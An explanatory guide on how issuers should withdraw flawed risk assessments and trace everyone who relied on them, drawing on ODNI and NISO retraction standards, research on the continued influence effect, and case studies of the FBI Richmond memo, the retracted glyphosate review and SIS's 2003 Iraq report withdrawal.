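Linking a notice to the original works best if software can do it. *Revision Recall* describes the technical standard that ODNI publishes for this. Its latest public version dates from November 2021, with a revision in May 2022. The standard uses XML, a text format that puts each piece of information between labelled tags, so a program can pick out the reason for a recall, for example, without interpreting prose.

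A notice in this format has separate fields for the title or subject of the affected product, the type of revision or recall, the date of the notice, the reason, and any action recipients must take. ODNI traces this list to Negroponte's 2005 memorandum.

With this information in a fixed place, an agency's document system could compare each incoming notice with its own files and put a warning on any match, without relying on an analyst's memory. Each agency still has to build such a system, and it can't match a report that someone has retyped or summarised in a slide.

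A small institute can copy the idea with a spreadsheet. If it publishes a list of its assessments with a number, a status, a date and a reason for each, the ministry's staff can check the list before they cite an assessment. A program can also check it if the institute always marks withdrawn assessments as "withdrawn" in the status column, rather than "see note" or "superseded?".

### How journals mark the original

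Scientific publishers have more detailed procedures for handling the document itself. NISO's recommended practice, which is voluntary, deals almost entirely with labels, links and databases because its working group assumed that someone else had already decided to retract.

The publisher puts "RETRACTED:" in front of the article's title. The colon shows that the word is a label and not part of the title. If the article isn't in English, the word appears in both English and the article's language. The publisher also watermarks the PDF, adds the date of retraction to the first page and puts the same date in a header on every page. Anyone who later receives only a few pages, without the cover, will still see the warning.

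Adding "RETRACTED:" to the title is useful because citations include the title, whereas a watermark stays in the PDF. When a researcher downloads a citation, the word should come with it and appear in the reference list of whatever the researcher writes next.

The retraction notice is a separate publication. Its title should identify the article, for instance by putting "RETRACTION OF:" before the article's title. The notice should be free to read even if the article is not, and the two should link to each other. NISO recommends putting the notice and the marked article online at the same time, since otherwise readers may find one without the other.

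Besides visible labels, articles and notices have metadata, the structured description that databases use to find and sort them. The practice lists 23 items of metadata for a retracted article and 20 for a notice, with eight essential items in each list. For the article, the essential items include the marked title, the publisher, the first author's name and the link to the notice.

NISO recommends giving the reason for a retraction but doesn't require it, because the law may limit what a publisher can disclose, for example about a university's finding of misconduct. It also warns that people and machines may take a missing reason to mean that there was nothing to report. American intelligence agencies must always give the reason, which is the better rule for a risk assessment. The ministry needs to know whether the cold oven affects only the fire rate or also the claim that fires stay inside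 the casing. If lawyers object to naming the person at fault, the institute can omit the name and still say which tests failed and which conclusions depended on them.

The two systems also disagree about numbering. ODNI wants the notice to carry the original's serial number. NISO wants the notice to have its own DOI, the permanent identifier for an online article, and lists shared DOIs among the practices that cause confusion. Each approach suits its setting. An analyst who searches a message archive by serial number will see the report and the recall together, but a DOI leads to one page, so it can't lead separately to the original and the notice. An institute with a website and a mailing list can get both benefits by giving the notice its own number and putting the original's number in the notice's title.

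If the same oven fault affected 12 of the institute's assessments, ODNI's rule would require 12 notices. NISO also prefers separate notices but accepts a single one when a publisher retracts several articles because of the same event. The notice's title lists the articles if there are three or fewer. If there are more, the title gives their number and the reason, and the notice links to each article. The ministry may hold only one of the 12 assessments and shouldn't have to search a list for it, so the institute should send each recipient separate notices for the assessments it holds and list all 12 on a page of its website.

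The publisher writes the notice, marks the article and informs the databases that index it. Companies that host articles send the notice and the marked version to everyone who received the original, through the same channels. Databases update their own records and link them to the notice. Authors should consider telling anyone else who holds a copy, such as a university archive, because the publisher may not know about those copies.

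NISO is much less demanding about work that builds on a retracted article. It says publishers should tell the people responsible for a study that relies heavily on the article, such as a meta-analysis, but only "where appropriate and feasible". Those people then decide what to do. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, have a duty to look for affected products of their own. An issuer can mark a withdrawn assessment the way journals mark retracted articles, and ask its recipients to accept the same duties as the agencies.

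Journal publishers don't generally watermark the PDF or change the title when they issue an expression of concern, so a reader of the PDF may not know that the editor has serious doubts. That practice would be dangerous for a risk assessment. If the institute warns people in the first week that its oven may have run cold, it should mark the file the same day, perhaps with "UNDER REVIEW: do not use for new decisions".

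COPE no longer recommends partial retractions of journal articles, according to NISO, because readers found it hard to tell which parts they could still use. If the battery assessment also had a sound chapter on water damage, the institute could withdraw the whole document and reissue that chapter under a new title and number. This takes longer than crossing out a section, but it leaves no document partly withdrawn.

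If a court order or a risk to someone's privacy forces a publisher to take an article down completely, a "tombstone" page should stay online with the title, the authors and the reason for the removal. An issuer that has to delete an assessment can do the same, so that people who follow an old link learn what happened to it.

### Why people use what they know was withdrawn

Labels and links help someone like the division chief, who knew about the notice but didn't connect it with the claim in front of him. They help less when a reader has seen and understood the notice but still reasons from the withdrawn claim, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*.

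Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the classic experiment in 1994. Their participants read a report about a warehouse fire, one statement at a time. An early statement suggested that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one corrected it. The participants then answered questions that tested their memory of the report and others that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. Experiments of this type normally use 10 to 15 statements, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

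Many participants remember the correction and still bring up the flammable liquids when they explain the fire. The effect remains even when experimenters warn people in advance that misinformation tends to persist. A line at the top of a notice asking readers to be careful therefore probably won't help much.

The standard design compares people who read the false cause and its correction, people who read the false cause without the correction, and people who never read the false cause. According to the summary of results in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction usually makes people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it.

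This third group is the right comparison for a withdrawal. The ministry's engineers should return to the 60% confidence they had before any tests, but the experiments suggest that their confidence will not fall that far.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a more recent version of the experiment. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals in the water. They then read that there was no evidence against the company and that it had complied with all standards. They still agreed that the company had disposed of the chemicals and should take responsibility. The institute has to issue a similar correction, since it too is reporting that evidence is missing.

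The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read something damaging about a person and then learned that it was false. The claim had a strong effect at first. After the retraction, one experiment found a small remaining effect, the other two found none, and a pooled analysis of all three was inconclusive. A fire-risk estimate has more in common with the cause of a warehouse fire than with someone's reputation, so the institute should expect some continued influence, though how much is hard to predict. An insurer setting a premium has more reason to get the answer right than a volunteer reading an invented story, but also more to redo if the answer changes.

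### Choosing the words

*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study that tracked readers' eye movements, reproduced the effect with new stories and found that a correction explicitly reminding readers of the original claim reduced the effect significantly. A notice should therefore repeat the withdrawn claim, including its figures. The study also found evidence against the backfire that many press officers would warn about, in which repeating a false claim makes it more familiar and so more believable.

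Repeating the claim also helps readers recognise which result is being withdrawn. The regulator knows the result only from the ministry's briefing, so it won't recognise a reference to "our assessment of 3 March". It may recognise the result if the notice adds that readers may know it as "about six fires a year nationwide". The institute can collect such phrases from speeches and press coverage before it writes the notice.

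A notice has to address the conclusion as well as the evidence. The CIA did this well in a June 2003 internal memorandum to its director, quoted in *Case Study*, about an alleged uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. The agency told him that the story rested on false documents and that it no longer believed there was "sufficient other reporting" to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. If it had mentioned only the documents, he might have assumed that the remaining reports were enough to support the conclusion.

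Vague reasons cause a similar problem. "The assessment no longer meets our quality standards" could refer to a bad oven or a missing signature. An engineer at the insurer who reads "The oven ran too cold" knows that any figure from the heat tests is worthless and that the data on the battery's weight are probably fine.

The notice should state what to use in place of the withdrawn figure. The formula in the insurer's pricing spreadsheet fails if the cell for the annual fire rate is empty, so someone will be tempted to re-enter the old number temporarily. If the institute has a better estimate, it should put this next to the old one. If it has none, it should say that it doesn't know the rate, so that the insurer has to choose and defend its own assumption.

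Some sentences do more harm than good. "We remain confident in the overall safety of the product" encourages readers to keep believing the 97% figure, and the institute has no evidence for that confidence. "Please be aware" gives readers nothing to do. An apology is fine, but it belongs at the end, because a busy official may read only the first two lines.

### A model notice

This notice is for the moment when the institute has confirmed that its oven ran cold but has not yet repeated the tests.

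> **WITHDRAWN: Fire Risk of the HB-2 Home Battery (assessment 417, 3 March).** Do not rely on this assessment, in which we said that 2 batteries in 100,000 would catch fire each year and that a fire would normally stay inside the casing. You may have seen the first figure as "about six fires a year nationwide". Our test oven ran too cold, so we have no evidence for either claim. We do not know the true risk. We expect new results in September. By 14 June, please (1) replace your copy with the marked one attached, (2) list every document and decision that used the assessment, (3) reconsider each of them without it, (4) forward this notice to everyone who received those documents, and (5) reply to say what you have done. Ingrid Maas, head of quality, made this decision and can answer questions (555 0142).

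The heading is also the email's subject line, so a recipient who never opens the message still learns the main point. "Withdrawn" comes first because phones cut off long subject lines.

The attached copy has the warning on every page but keeps the original's file name. When the official at the ministry saves it to the shared folder, it replaces the old version, and existing links open the marked copy. The marked copy retains the original text so that people can check which of their own sentences came from it.

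The institute asks for a reply in the notice because it otherwise can't tell whether a ministry has dealt with the problem or never saw the message because a spam filter caught it. The notice includes a reply date so that the institute knows when to telephone ministries that haven't answered.

If the institute later repairs the oven and finds a rate of 40 fires per 100,000, it will have to write again to everyone who received this notice. The notice told them the risk was unknown, and some will have kept the batteries in their hallways while they waited.

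## Finding every body that relied on the assessment

The institute can notify the battery's maker and the ministry in an afternoon, because only they are on its mailing list. The regulator, the housing association and the insurer aren't on it. Asking the maker and the ministry to forward the notice helps only if they do it and remember everyone they gave the figure to.

The gap between the original distribution list and the full audience grows quickly as the audience grows. Suppose an issuer sends an assessment to 40 bodies, and nine of them each write a derived product and send it to 25 others, with no overlap between any of these groups. The assessment then has 265 readers, 225 of them through derived products. If every reader used the assessment, a notice to the original list reaches 40 of 265, or 15%, even when every address works and every recipient reads the message.

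If all nine derived products had gone to the same 25 readers, the total would be 65 and the share reached by the notice would rise to 62%. If there were another round of copying, and nine of the 225 readers each wrote something for 25 new people, the total would be 490 and the share would fall to 8%. An issuer can't tell which of these situations it is in until it starts tracing.

### Drawing the graph

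It helps to draw the reliance as a directed graph, in which each node is a document or a decision and each arrow runs from a source to something that relied on it. For example, an arrow runs from the institute's assessment to the ministry's briefing because the official used the assessment in the briefing. Decisions need their own nodes. The minister's choice to subsidise 300,000 batteries matters more than most of the documents that cite the assessment, but it may not appear in any of them.

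The search works outward from the withdrawn assessment:

1. Put the assessment on a list of items to check.
2. Take the next unchecked item and find everything for which someone used it as an input.
3. For each thing found, ask what would be left of it without the withdrawn claim, and mark it accordingly.
4. Add it to the end of the list, unless it is already there or has nothing to do with the claim.
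5. Go back to step 2, and finish when no unchecked items remain.

New items go to the end of the list, so the institute deals with the ministry before it deals with the ministry's readers. Checking whether an item is already on the list stops the search from looping when two documents cite each other.

Here is part of the result for the battery, supposing that the regulator also had a fire brigade's survey of hallway fires.

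| Item | What its author took from the assessment | What is left without it | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's briefing | "About six fires a year" | No estimate of fires | Falls |
| Minister's subsidy decision | The estimate in the briefing | The case for cheaper solar storage | Recheck |
| Regulator's guidance | The estimate in the briefing | The fire brigade's survey | Recheck |
| Insurer's premium | The fire rate | Nothing | Falls |
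| Trade magazine's list of battery tests | "2 in 100,000" | The rest of the list | Repeats |
| Landlords' leaflet that cites the guidance on hallway widths | Nothing | The whole leaflet | Stop |

The search should stop only at items that neither depend on the withdrawn claim nor repeat it. The magazine's editor drew no conclusion from the figure, so nothing in the magazine depends on it, but a reader could still have copied the figure from there into a safety case.

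The institute can draw most of the arrows itself, but it can't fill in the last column, because only the regulator knows how much weight the brigade's survey carried in its guidance. If the regulator is slow to answer, the institute should assume the guidance depends on the survey and contact the guidance's readers, since the result of a wrong assumption is just an unnecessary email.

### How a computer retracts a premise

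Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1970s. A program that reasons from assumptions sometimes has to drop one and then find every conclusion that depended on it. Jon Doyle, then at MIT, described a general solution in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979).

Doyle's system stores each belief with its justifications. A belief can have several, and each one lists the other beliefs it depends on. The system labels a belief "in" while at least one of its justifications holds and "out" when none does. An "out" belief may still be true, so the label fits a withdrawn assessment well.

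When a premise goes out, the system follows the stored justifications and suspends the label of every belief whose current support depends on that premise. It then rechecks the suspended beliefs. Any belief with another justification that still holds comes back in, and the others go out. In the battery case, the system would suspend the regulator's guidance, then restore it if the brigade's survey was enough to support it alone.

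The system keeps the justifications for beliefs it has withdrawn, so if the premise is later reinstated, it can restore the conclusions without working them out again. The institute should keep its graph for the same reason. If someone later finds that the oven was working properly, the graph will list everyone who needs to be told.

Doyle also dealt with circular support, which is easy to miss by hand. Suppose the regulator's guidance cites the ministry's briefing, and the ministry then updates the briefing to cite the guidance as evidence that the batteries are safe. With the institute's assessment gone, each document still seems to have a source. Doyle's system would stop accepting both documents' claims, because it accepts a belief only if its reasons lead back to something other than the belief itself.

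Some justifications in the system hold only while another belief is not accepted. For example, the insurer might require a sprinkler in any hallway with a battery unit unless it has evidence that fires stay inside the casing. Once the assessment that supplied this evidence is withdrawn, the exception lapses and the sprinkler rule applies again. A body that looks only for conclusions to cancel will miss the reinstated rule, so it should also check which ordinary precautions it dropped because of the assessment.

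The comparison is limited because Doyle's labels have only two values, whereas the ministry's engineers have to lower their confidence from 97% to 60%. More importantly, the program records every justification as it runs. Officials mostly don't, so an issuer has to work out afterwards what relied on what, using whatever records exist.

### How far a forwarded notice gets

The graph also gives a rough idea of who will receive the notice if everyone simply forwards it. If each link works 80% of the time, the housing association, three steps from the institute, has only a 51% chance of receiving it.

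That figure holds only if there is one path and the links fail independently, meaning that a failure at the ministry doesn't change the chance of a failure at the regulator. Real links often fail together. If all three bodies use the same spam filter and nothing else ever fails, the notice gets through everywhere or nowhere, and the probability is 0.8. If the failures never coincide, the probability falls to 0.4. So 0.51 is a reasonable guess within a wide range.

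A separate three-step path would raise the association's chance of hearing to 0.76, if the two paths are independent. A direct message from the institute, as reliable as any other link, would raise it to 0.8. Messaging a traced body directly is therefore slightly more reliable than two chains of forwarding, and much quicker.

With the same numbers, each original recipient hears of the withdrawal with probability 0.8 and each reader of a derived product with probability 0.64, so on average 66% of the 265 readers hear. This average is a little misleading because all 25 readers of each derived product depend on the same author to forward the news. If each author's forwarding reaches either all 25 or none of them, the chance that all nine groups hear is only about 2%, so the issuer should expect to miss at least one whole group.

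The issuer can fix this with little work by telephoning the nine authors until each has forwarded the notice. This raises the expected reach to about 98%, even if the issuer does nothing more about the other 31 recipients. So the issuer should first find out whether each recipient wrote something for other people.

### Where to find the arrows

No single record contains the whole graph. The usual sources each cover a different part of it.

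| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution list | The people to whom the issuer sent the assessment | Forwarded copies and everything that recipients wrote |
| Access log | The accounts that opened the file, with dates | Email attachments, printouts, and whether the reader used what they read |
| Source notes | The inputs that an author acknowledged | Inputs that the author forgot or chose not to cite |
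| Citation index | Scholarly articles that list the work as a reference | Most documents by governments and companies |
| Retraction Watch data in Crossref | Articles that journals have retracted | The people who relied on them, and any assessment published outside a journal |
| Database of policy documents | Public documents by governments and think tanks that cite the work | Internal papers, and references too vague for software to match |

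Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, acquired Retraction Watch's database of retractions in 2023 and made it free to use. The data are more useful to a relying body than to an issuer. A ministry can compare the references in its own reports with the database every month and find retracted articles without waiting for a notice. The database would not include the battery assessment, because no journal published it.

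Source notes are the best of these records, because the person who used the assessment wrote them at the time. The American Intelligence Community's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. Each endnote must contain an identifier that leads unambiguously to the source. Background reading goes in a separate optional list, so a later searcher can usually tell whether a product relied on a source or only mentioned it. Without notes like these, agencies would find it very hard to meet their duty under Memorandum 200 (01) to find their own affected products.

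Analysts must also cite the most original suitable source. An analyst who first saw a claim in another agency's summary should cite the report behind it. If that report is recalled, a search for work that cites it will find the analyst's. But if whoever wrote the summary introduced the error, the endnote won't show that the analyst relied on the summary.

The notes have gaps even when everyone follows the rules. The directive covers only product types that agencies have designated. Agencies must keep a fully sourced copy, but they remove the sourcing from the versions they publish, so an outside researcher who relies on a public version can't check it against a list of recalls.

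The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* notes that a steady run of articles on one subject in the President's Daily Brief gave an impression of confirmation, even when all the reports came from the same source. On a graph, readers would see arrows from one man, Curveball, to every article that rested on him alone.

### Speech and uncited use

None of these records would capture what the official told the minister in the car. The intelligence directive requires analysts who cite a telephone call or chat in a written product to keep a record of it, normally for at least a year, but this doesn't cover an official who reads an assessment and then talks about it.

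The institute should ask the official which meetings about batteries they attended in the two months after the assessment arrived, who else was there, and what anyone said about fires. This works better than asking "Did you use the assessment?", which tends to get a quick no. Diaries and agendas help people remember.

To find documents that use the figure without citing the assessment, the institute should search for each form the figure might have taken, such as "2 in 100,000", "0.002%" and "six fires a year". It should also search for numbers that other people worked out from the figure. For example, an insurer with 50,000 of the batteries on its books would have written "one claim a year".

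A method ecologists use to count fish can also estimate how many relying bodies a search has missed. Suppose a search of documents finds 30 bodies, a round of interviews finds 20, and 12 appear in both. The interviews found 12 of the 30 bodies in the documents, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all relying bodies, there are 20/0.4, or 50, in total. The two searches together found 38, so about 12 are still missing.

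The estimate will usually be too low because it assumes that the searches are independent, when they tend to find the same bodies. Both are likely to find a body that wrote a long report on the assessment and to miss one whose director only heard about it in conversation. The institute should treat 12 as a minimum and keep looking.

### The Richmond memo

On 23 January 2023 the FBI's field office in Richmond, Virginia, published an internal memo on a supposed link between violent racist extremists and what its analysts called "radical-traditionalist" Catholicism. The memo leaked on 8 February, and FBI leaders ordered it removed. The FBI's Directorate of Intelligence then reviewed the memo and found little support for its claim that such extremists were increasingly interested in the ideology. The analysts had described three individuals, one of them dead, and had set no baseline for measuring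 an increase. Grassley (2025) attached that review to a letter to Kash Patel.

FBI director Christopher Wray told Congress in July 2023 that the memo was "a single product by a single field office". This is roughly right about who wrote it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that two Richmond analysts conceived and drafted it, and contacted the Portland and Milwaukee offices only to confirm details of one case in each. Grassley disputes that the contact was so limited, citing an email in which a Richmond analyst asked to "pick [the] brain" of a colleague in Milwaukee.

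The phrase "a single product" is harder to defend, because the inspector general also found that the analysts had shared a draft with an analyst at headquarters and, on 2 February, sent her a draft report for the FBI's senior leaders with almost the same content. That report was a derived product, although nobody published it.

Accounts of the memo's audience differ widely. *Grassley Oversight Unveils Disturbing Extent of FBI's Anti-Catholic Bias*, from Chuck Grassley's office, puts the audience at over 1,000 FBI employees. A working group set up under the Trump administration to examine alleged political misuse of law enforcement gives a much smaller figure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Richmond Domain Perspective Report* (2026). It counts 19 analysts from 13 field offices and 10 other people who opened the memo in the 15 days before its removal.

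Both figures could be correct if more than 1,000 people received the memo, or a link to it, and 29 opened the file. The smaller count comes from an email by one of the memo's drafters, who had no reason to exaggerate. The working group strongly criticized the memo but still published the count, which is some reason to believe it. Neither figure measures how many people used the memo.

The inspector general's review covered how the analysts came to write the memo and what was in it. It left the memo's removal to the FBI's own inspectors and gave no count of readers, so it doesn't settle where the memo went. OSV News' *FBI memo with 'anti-Catholic terminology' said to be distributed* reports both Grassley's figure and that the inspector general found no evidence of religious bias. The two are compatible, since Grassley's figure concerns the memo's distribution and the inspector general's finding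 concerns the analysts' motives.

A list of 29 names is more useful for sending notices than a total of 1,000 without names. The FBI put those names at risk. According to an email that Grassley cites, an official whose name the bureau redacted had ordered technical staff to "pull down" a spreadsheet of the users who had opened the memo. Grassley also writes that the deputy director, Paul Abbate, ordered the permanent removal of the memo along with "any edits or references". Removing references also erases the record of which documents cited the memo. The FBI's inspectors later couldn't establish whether managers in Richmond had given certain feedback, because staff had cleared every mention of the memo from the office's internal site. An issuer should save the access log and search for references before it takes anything down.

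On the day of the leak, the FBI's Counterterrorism Division searched the Sentinel system for the phrase "radical traditionalist Catholic" and found 13 documents and 5 attachments. Grassley's office calls the 13 documents "additional". The House Judiciary Committee's *How the Biden-Wray FBI Manufactured a False Narrative of Catholic Americans* (2025) describes them in one place as including the memo and in another as additional to it. The division's email lists the memo first, so the memo appears to be one of the 13.

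Only one item on the list, a monthly counterterrorism roundup that the Tampa office filed on 6 February, cites the memo, so its readers needed an onward notice. The FBI filed the other documents between 2009 and 2022, before the memo existed, so they can't have relied on it. Most cite the Southern Poverty Law Center, an advocacy organisation that publishes lists of hate groups and that the Richmond analysts also used as a source. These documents are evidence that the FBI used the phrase long before 2023, which matters to Grassley's investigation, but their readers didn't need a notice about the memo.

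The search also missed the draft report for senior leaders, probably because the analysts had emailed it and never filed it in Sentinel. It missed the emails in which staff in Buffalo noticed that two of the nine groups named in the memo were in their area. Grassley worries that field offices may have placed such groups under suspicion. The Buffalo emails show that staff there had read the memo and thought about it, but someone would have had to ask them what they did next.

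Dates can show that some actions did not rely on a document, but people may have seen a draft before publication. The House committee says that the FBI took investigative steps based on the memo's content, including opening an assessment of a priest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Richmond office opened assessments of two priests on 5 and 20 January, before it published the memo. Both assessments and the memo grew out of the same criminal case. But the analysts had been drafting the memo since November, so an early version could have influenced colleagues. The FBI closed both assessments within a week of the leak.

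The authors' own computers are another place to look. On 17 March, more than a month after the removal, one of the two analysts wrote that he had spent the day "tinkering" with the memo.

### The glyphosate review

A review of the weedkiller Roundup by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro circulated for 25 years, compared with about two weeks for the Richmond memo. The review, published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000, concluded that Roundup, then made by Monsanto, posed no health risk to humans.

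Lawsuits made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) quotes one in which an employee proposed that the company write a paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. The journal retracted that review in November 2025. According to ScienceAlert, the retraction notice cited several problems that undermined the academic integrity of the article and its conclusions.

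Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, had by then traced the review's use in scientific papers, Wikipedia and official documents. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* reports that the review was among the top 0.1% most-cited academic papers on glyphosate. WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026) says that hundreds of academic papers and dozens of government documents cited it without caveat.

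The government documents are more important because officials act on them. Kaurov and Oreskes (Undark, 2025) give the example of a 2011 publication in which the Canadian Forest Service answered a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer by referring to the review, and added that such reviews were the most credible sources available. In 2024, seven years after the emails became public, Health New Zealand used the review as evidence that glyphosate has low acute toxicity, in a guideline for officers who investigate the drift of farm chemicals.

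These citations show that regulators referred to the review, but not how much they relied on it. The New Zealand officials may have had plenty of other evidence for low acute toxicity, which means that a single exposure does little immediate harm. The Canadian answer on cancer seems to rely more heavily on the review. Kaurov goes further in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, saying that the review was guiding regulatory decisions worldwide. The study makes this plausible, but a count of citations can't establish that any regulator would have decided differently without the review.

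Each agency would have to work that out from its own files and check whether the other studies it considered also rely on the review. As with the battery, being unable to rely on the review is not evidence of danger.

Kaurov says that he and Oreskes were the first to ask for a retraction, in July 2025. If so, the journal went about eight years without a formal request, even though the emails were public. An official who checked the review against a retraction database in 2024 would have found nothing wrong. These databases record what journals have done, so they don't show a flaw that is widely known but has not been acted on.

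Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction. If it does, the documents that Kaurov and Oreskes found will be the obvious starting point for telling people that the review has been reinstated.

Tracing on this scale used to be impractical. Kaurov said in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* that AI had helped a great deal, because nobody could read every policy document and every Wikipedia edit. He also said that AI models learn from Wikipedia and may keep repeating a claim for some time after editors remove it. The journal can write to Health New Zealand, but it has no comparable way to correct a trained model or notify the people who ask it about weedkiller.

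In June 2026 a publisher was also investigating two more papers on glyphosate, in the journal *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, after Kaurov, Oreskes and a colleague, Jason MacLean, pressed for their retraction. Monsanto's internal documents mention both papers' authors. Both papers deserve a check whether or not they cite the 2000 review, because the suspected fault lies in how the company produced research. A search that traced only the work relying on the review could miss them. Someone has to trace what else came from the cause of the fault, just as the institute must check everything it tested in the same oven.

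## Getting the notice to ministers, agency heads and other senior readers

The institute can trace the battery assessment as far as the ministry, but a notice sent there goes to an inbox that the minister never opens. Senior people seldom read assessments. They hear a summary from an adviser, repeat it in public, and trust their staff to tell them if anything changes. A ministry can therefore file a withdrawal notice correctly while its minister keeps quoting the withdrawn figure.

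The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official investigation of Britain's part in the Iraq war, traced how news of a similar withdrawal in 2003 passed from office to office in the British government.

### How SIS briefed the prime minister

In September 2002 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, issued two reports from a new source whose reliability it was still assessing. The first, dated 11 September, said that Iraq had sped up its production of chemical and biological agents and had built more facilities. To protect the source, SIS gave it only to a few named senior officials. The report didn't make clear that SIS had no direct contact with the sub-source who supposedly knew about the weapons. Someone else was passing on what he was supposed to have said.

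The next day the head of SIS, Sir Richard Dearlove, briefed the prime minister, Tony Blair, in person. He stressed how important the source might become, but also said it was unproven. The government was about to publish a dossier on Iraq's weapons, and the officials drafting it relied on the report when they wrote that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents. A second report, on 23 September, described nerve agents loaded into "linked hollow glass spheres".

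By December some SIS officers doubted the story. In mid-February 2003 SIS learned that its source had been lying to it. It didn't tell No. 10, the prime minister's office, and Britain went to war the following month.

On 1 April John Scarlett asked SIS how reliable the sourcing was. He chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees the government's intelligence assessments. An SIS officer gave him "only the briefest details", saying that SIS was no longer in contact with its source and was trying to reach the sub-source. Two days later SIS merged the September reports into one and sent it to a wider readership, though not to the original senior readers. The merged report contained little new intelligence but several new comments, including one that the glass spheres were "remarkably similar" to a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*. A recipient had noticed the similarity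 when the second report first went round, and the Inquiry found no evidence that SIS had told the other original readers.

SIS finally met the sub-source in June. He denied supplying any of the material, and SIS concluded that its source had lied from the outset. On 29 July it withdrew the reports in a memorandum to most of the original recipients, including the private offices of the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, and the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon. A private office is the small team of civil servants that handles a minister's papers. SIS didn't send the memorandum to No. 10 or to the private office of the chancellor, Gordon Brown.

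On 30 July, the day after the withdrawal, the head of SIS, Dearlove, wrote to Blair to introduce the service's annual report. SIS therefore had a way to reach the prime minister. Dearlove said he was confident that the pre-war intelligence picture SIS had contributed to "will be proved correct". Neither the letter nor the annual report mentioned doubts about any of the Iraq intelligence.

### Four ways to miss a withdrawal

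| Reader | What happened | How he found out |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | SIS never sent the notice to No. 10. | Through the Butler Review, an official review of the intelligence that reported in July 2004 |
| Hoon | The notice went to his private office, but he did not learn of it. | Through the Butler Review |
| Straw | The notice went to his private office, but he learned of the withdrawal from a later request about something else. | In September 2003, when SIS asked his permission to show the reports to a committee |
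| Lord Hutton, a judge leading a public inquiry | At least one witness knew of the withdrawal, but nobody told the inquiry. | Not from any witness to his inquiry |

A better address list would have got the notice to Blair, but it wouldn't have helped Hoon, who was unaware of the notice for about a year even though SIS could prove it had sent it to his office. The Iraq Inquiry observed that SIS withdrew the reports in "a very low key manner" compared with how it had issued them, and thought that this and the timing might explain why nobody drew the notice to Hoon's attention. The timing probably mattered because ministers tend to be away in August.

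Straw found out sooner than Hoon, but only by luck. SIS needed his agreement to show the September reports to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), the group of parliamentarians that oversees the agencies. He learned from the letter requesting it that SIS had withdrawn the reports. If the committee had shown no interest, he might have waited as long as Hoon did.

Hutton was investigating the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert caught up in a public row over the dossier. Dearlove testified that the information in the dossier was "sound", though he had already told the ISC about the withdrawn reports on 17 July. When journalists asked a year later why nobody had told Hutton, Blair's spokesman said that SIS had still been checking the intelligence, and that Hutton was looking into the separate claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of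 an order.

The spokesman's first reason is weak, because SIS had decided in June that the source was a fabricator and had formally withdrawn the reports in July. His second is better, since the 45-minute claim did come from another source. But Hutton also heard from Brian Jones, the former head of a defence intelligence branch whose experts never saw the restricted reports. After Jones's evidence, Dearlove sought permission to show those reports to the ISC, which suggests he saw their relevance. The ISC knew about the withdrawal but did not mention it in its own report that September, which said the committee had seen the sensitive intelligence and understood why officials had relied on it.

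### What SIS said about it

A senior SIS officer whom the Inquiry calls SIS4 thought the omission of No. 10 was a cock-up. He said withdrawal notices are "not the sort of thing ministers get up early to read", and he imagined that the officer who sent this one had assumed No. 10 would not be interested. He also recalled that Blair had said something inaccurate to Hutton as a result, but the Inquiry corrected him. Blair had not done so, though his spokesman had commented on the matter in 2004.

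SIS4's account is plausible, partly because SIS had misjudged who relied on the reports. The Inquiry found that the officials who drafted JIC assessments had used the first report for some of the dossier's central judgements. But SIS's letter to Scarlett in April said that nobody had drawn on the reports for the dossier, and an internal minute of 3 July said that the officials were wrong to claim they had done so. An officer who thought the reports had never mattered could easily suppose that the prime minister didn't need to know they were false.

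However, the same minute shows that its author also wanted to keep the withdrawal from causing "wide-spread scepticism" about SIS's other reporting on chemical weapons, since nobody had yet found any. Someone trying to limit the damage has little reason to make a notice conspicuous, though this doesn't show that anyone deliberately left No. 10 off the list. The memorandum's wording also fits the aim of limiting damage. It said that the discredited source did "not necessarily invalidate" what the reports said, some of which agreed with other reporting. That was logically fair, but naming the other reporting would have been more useful because readers could then have judged it for themselves.

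The Inquiry held Dearlove responsible. He should have told Scarlett about the doubts and made sure that Blair and Straw knew about them. When he told the ISC about the withdrawal, he should have made sure that ministers knew too. A warning in February probably wouldn't have stopped the war, because the government had other reports that it then believed. Even so, Blair was entitled to know that a source his intelligence chief had described to him in person was a liar.

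### A better withdrawal in 2004

SIS did much better the next time. On 2 June 2004 it told the Foreign Office it had doubts about the sources behind the 45-minute claim. Straw asked for the papers to go to Blair "without delay", and Blair discussed them with his foreign policy adviser, Sir Nigel Sheinwald, on 5 June. Blair then asked for "a clear damage assessment" and wanted to know how the overall picture would change, where the other main sources stood and whether Curveball's material was true.

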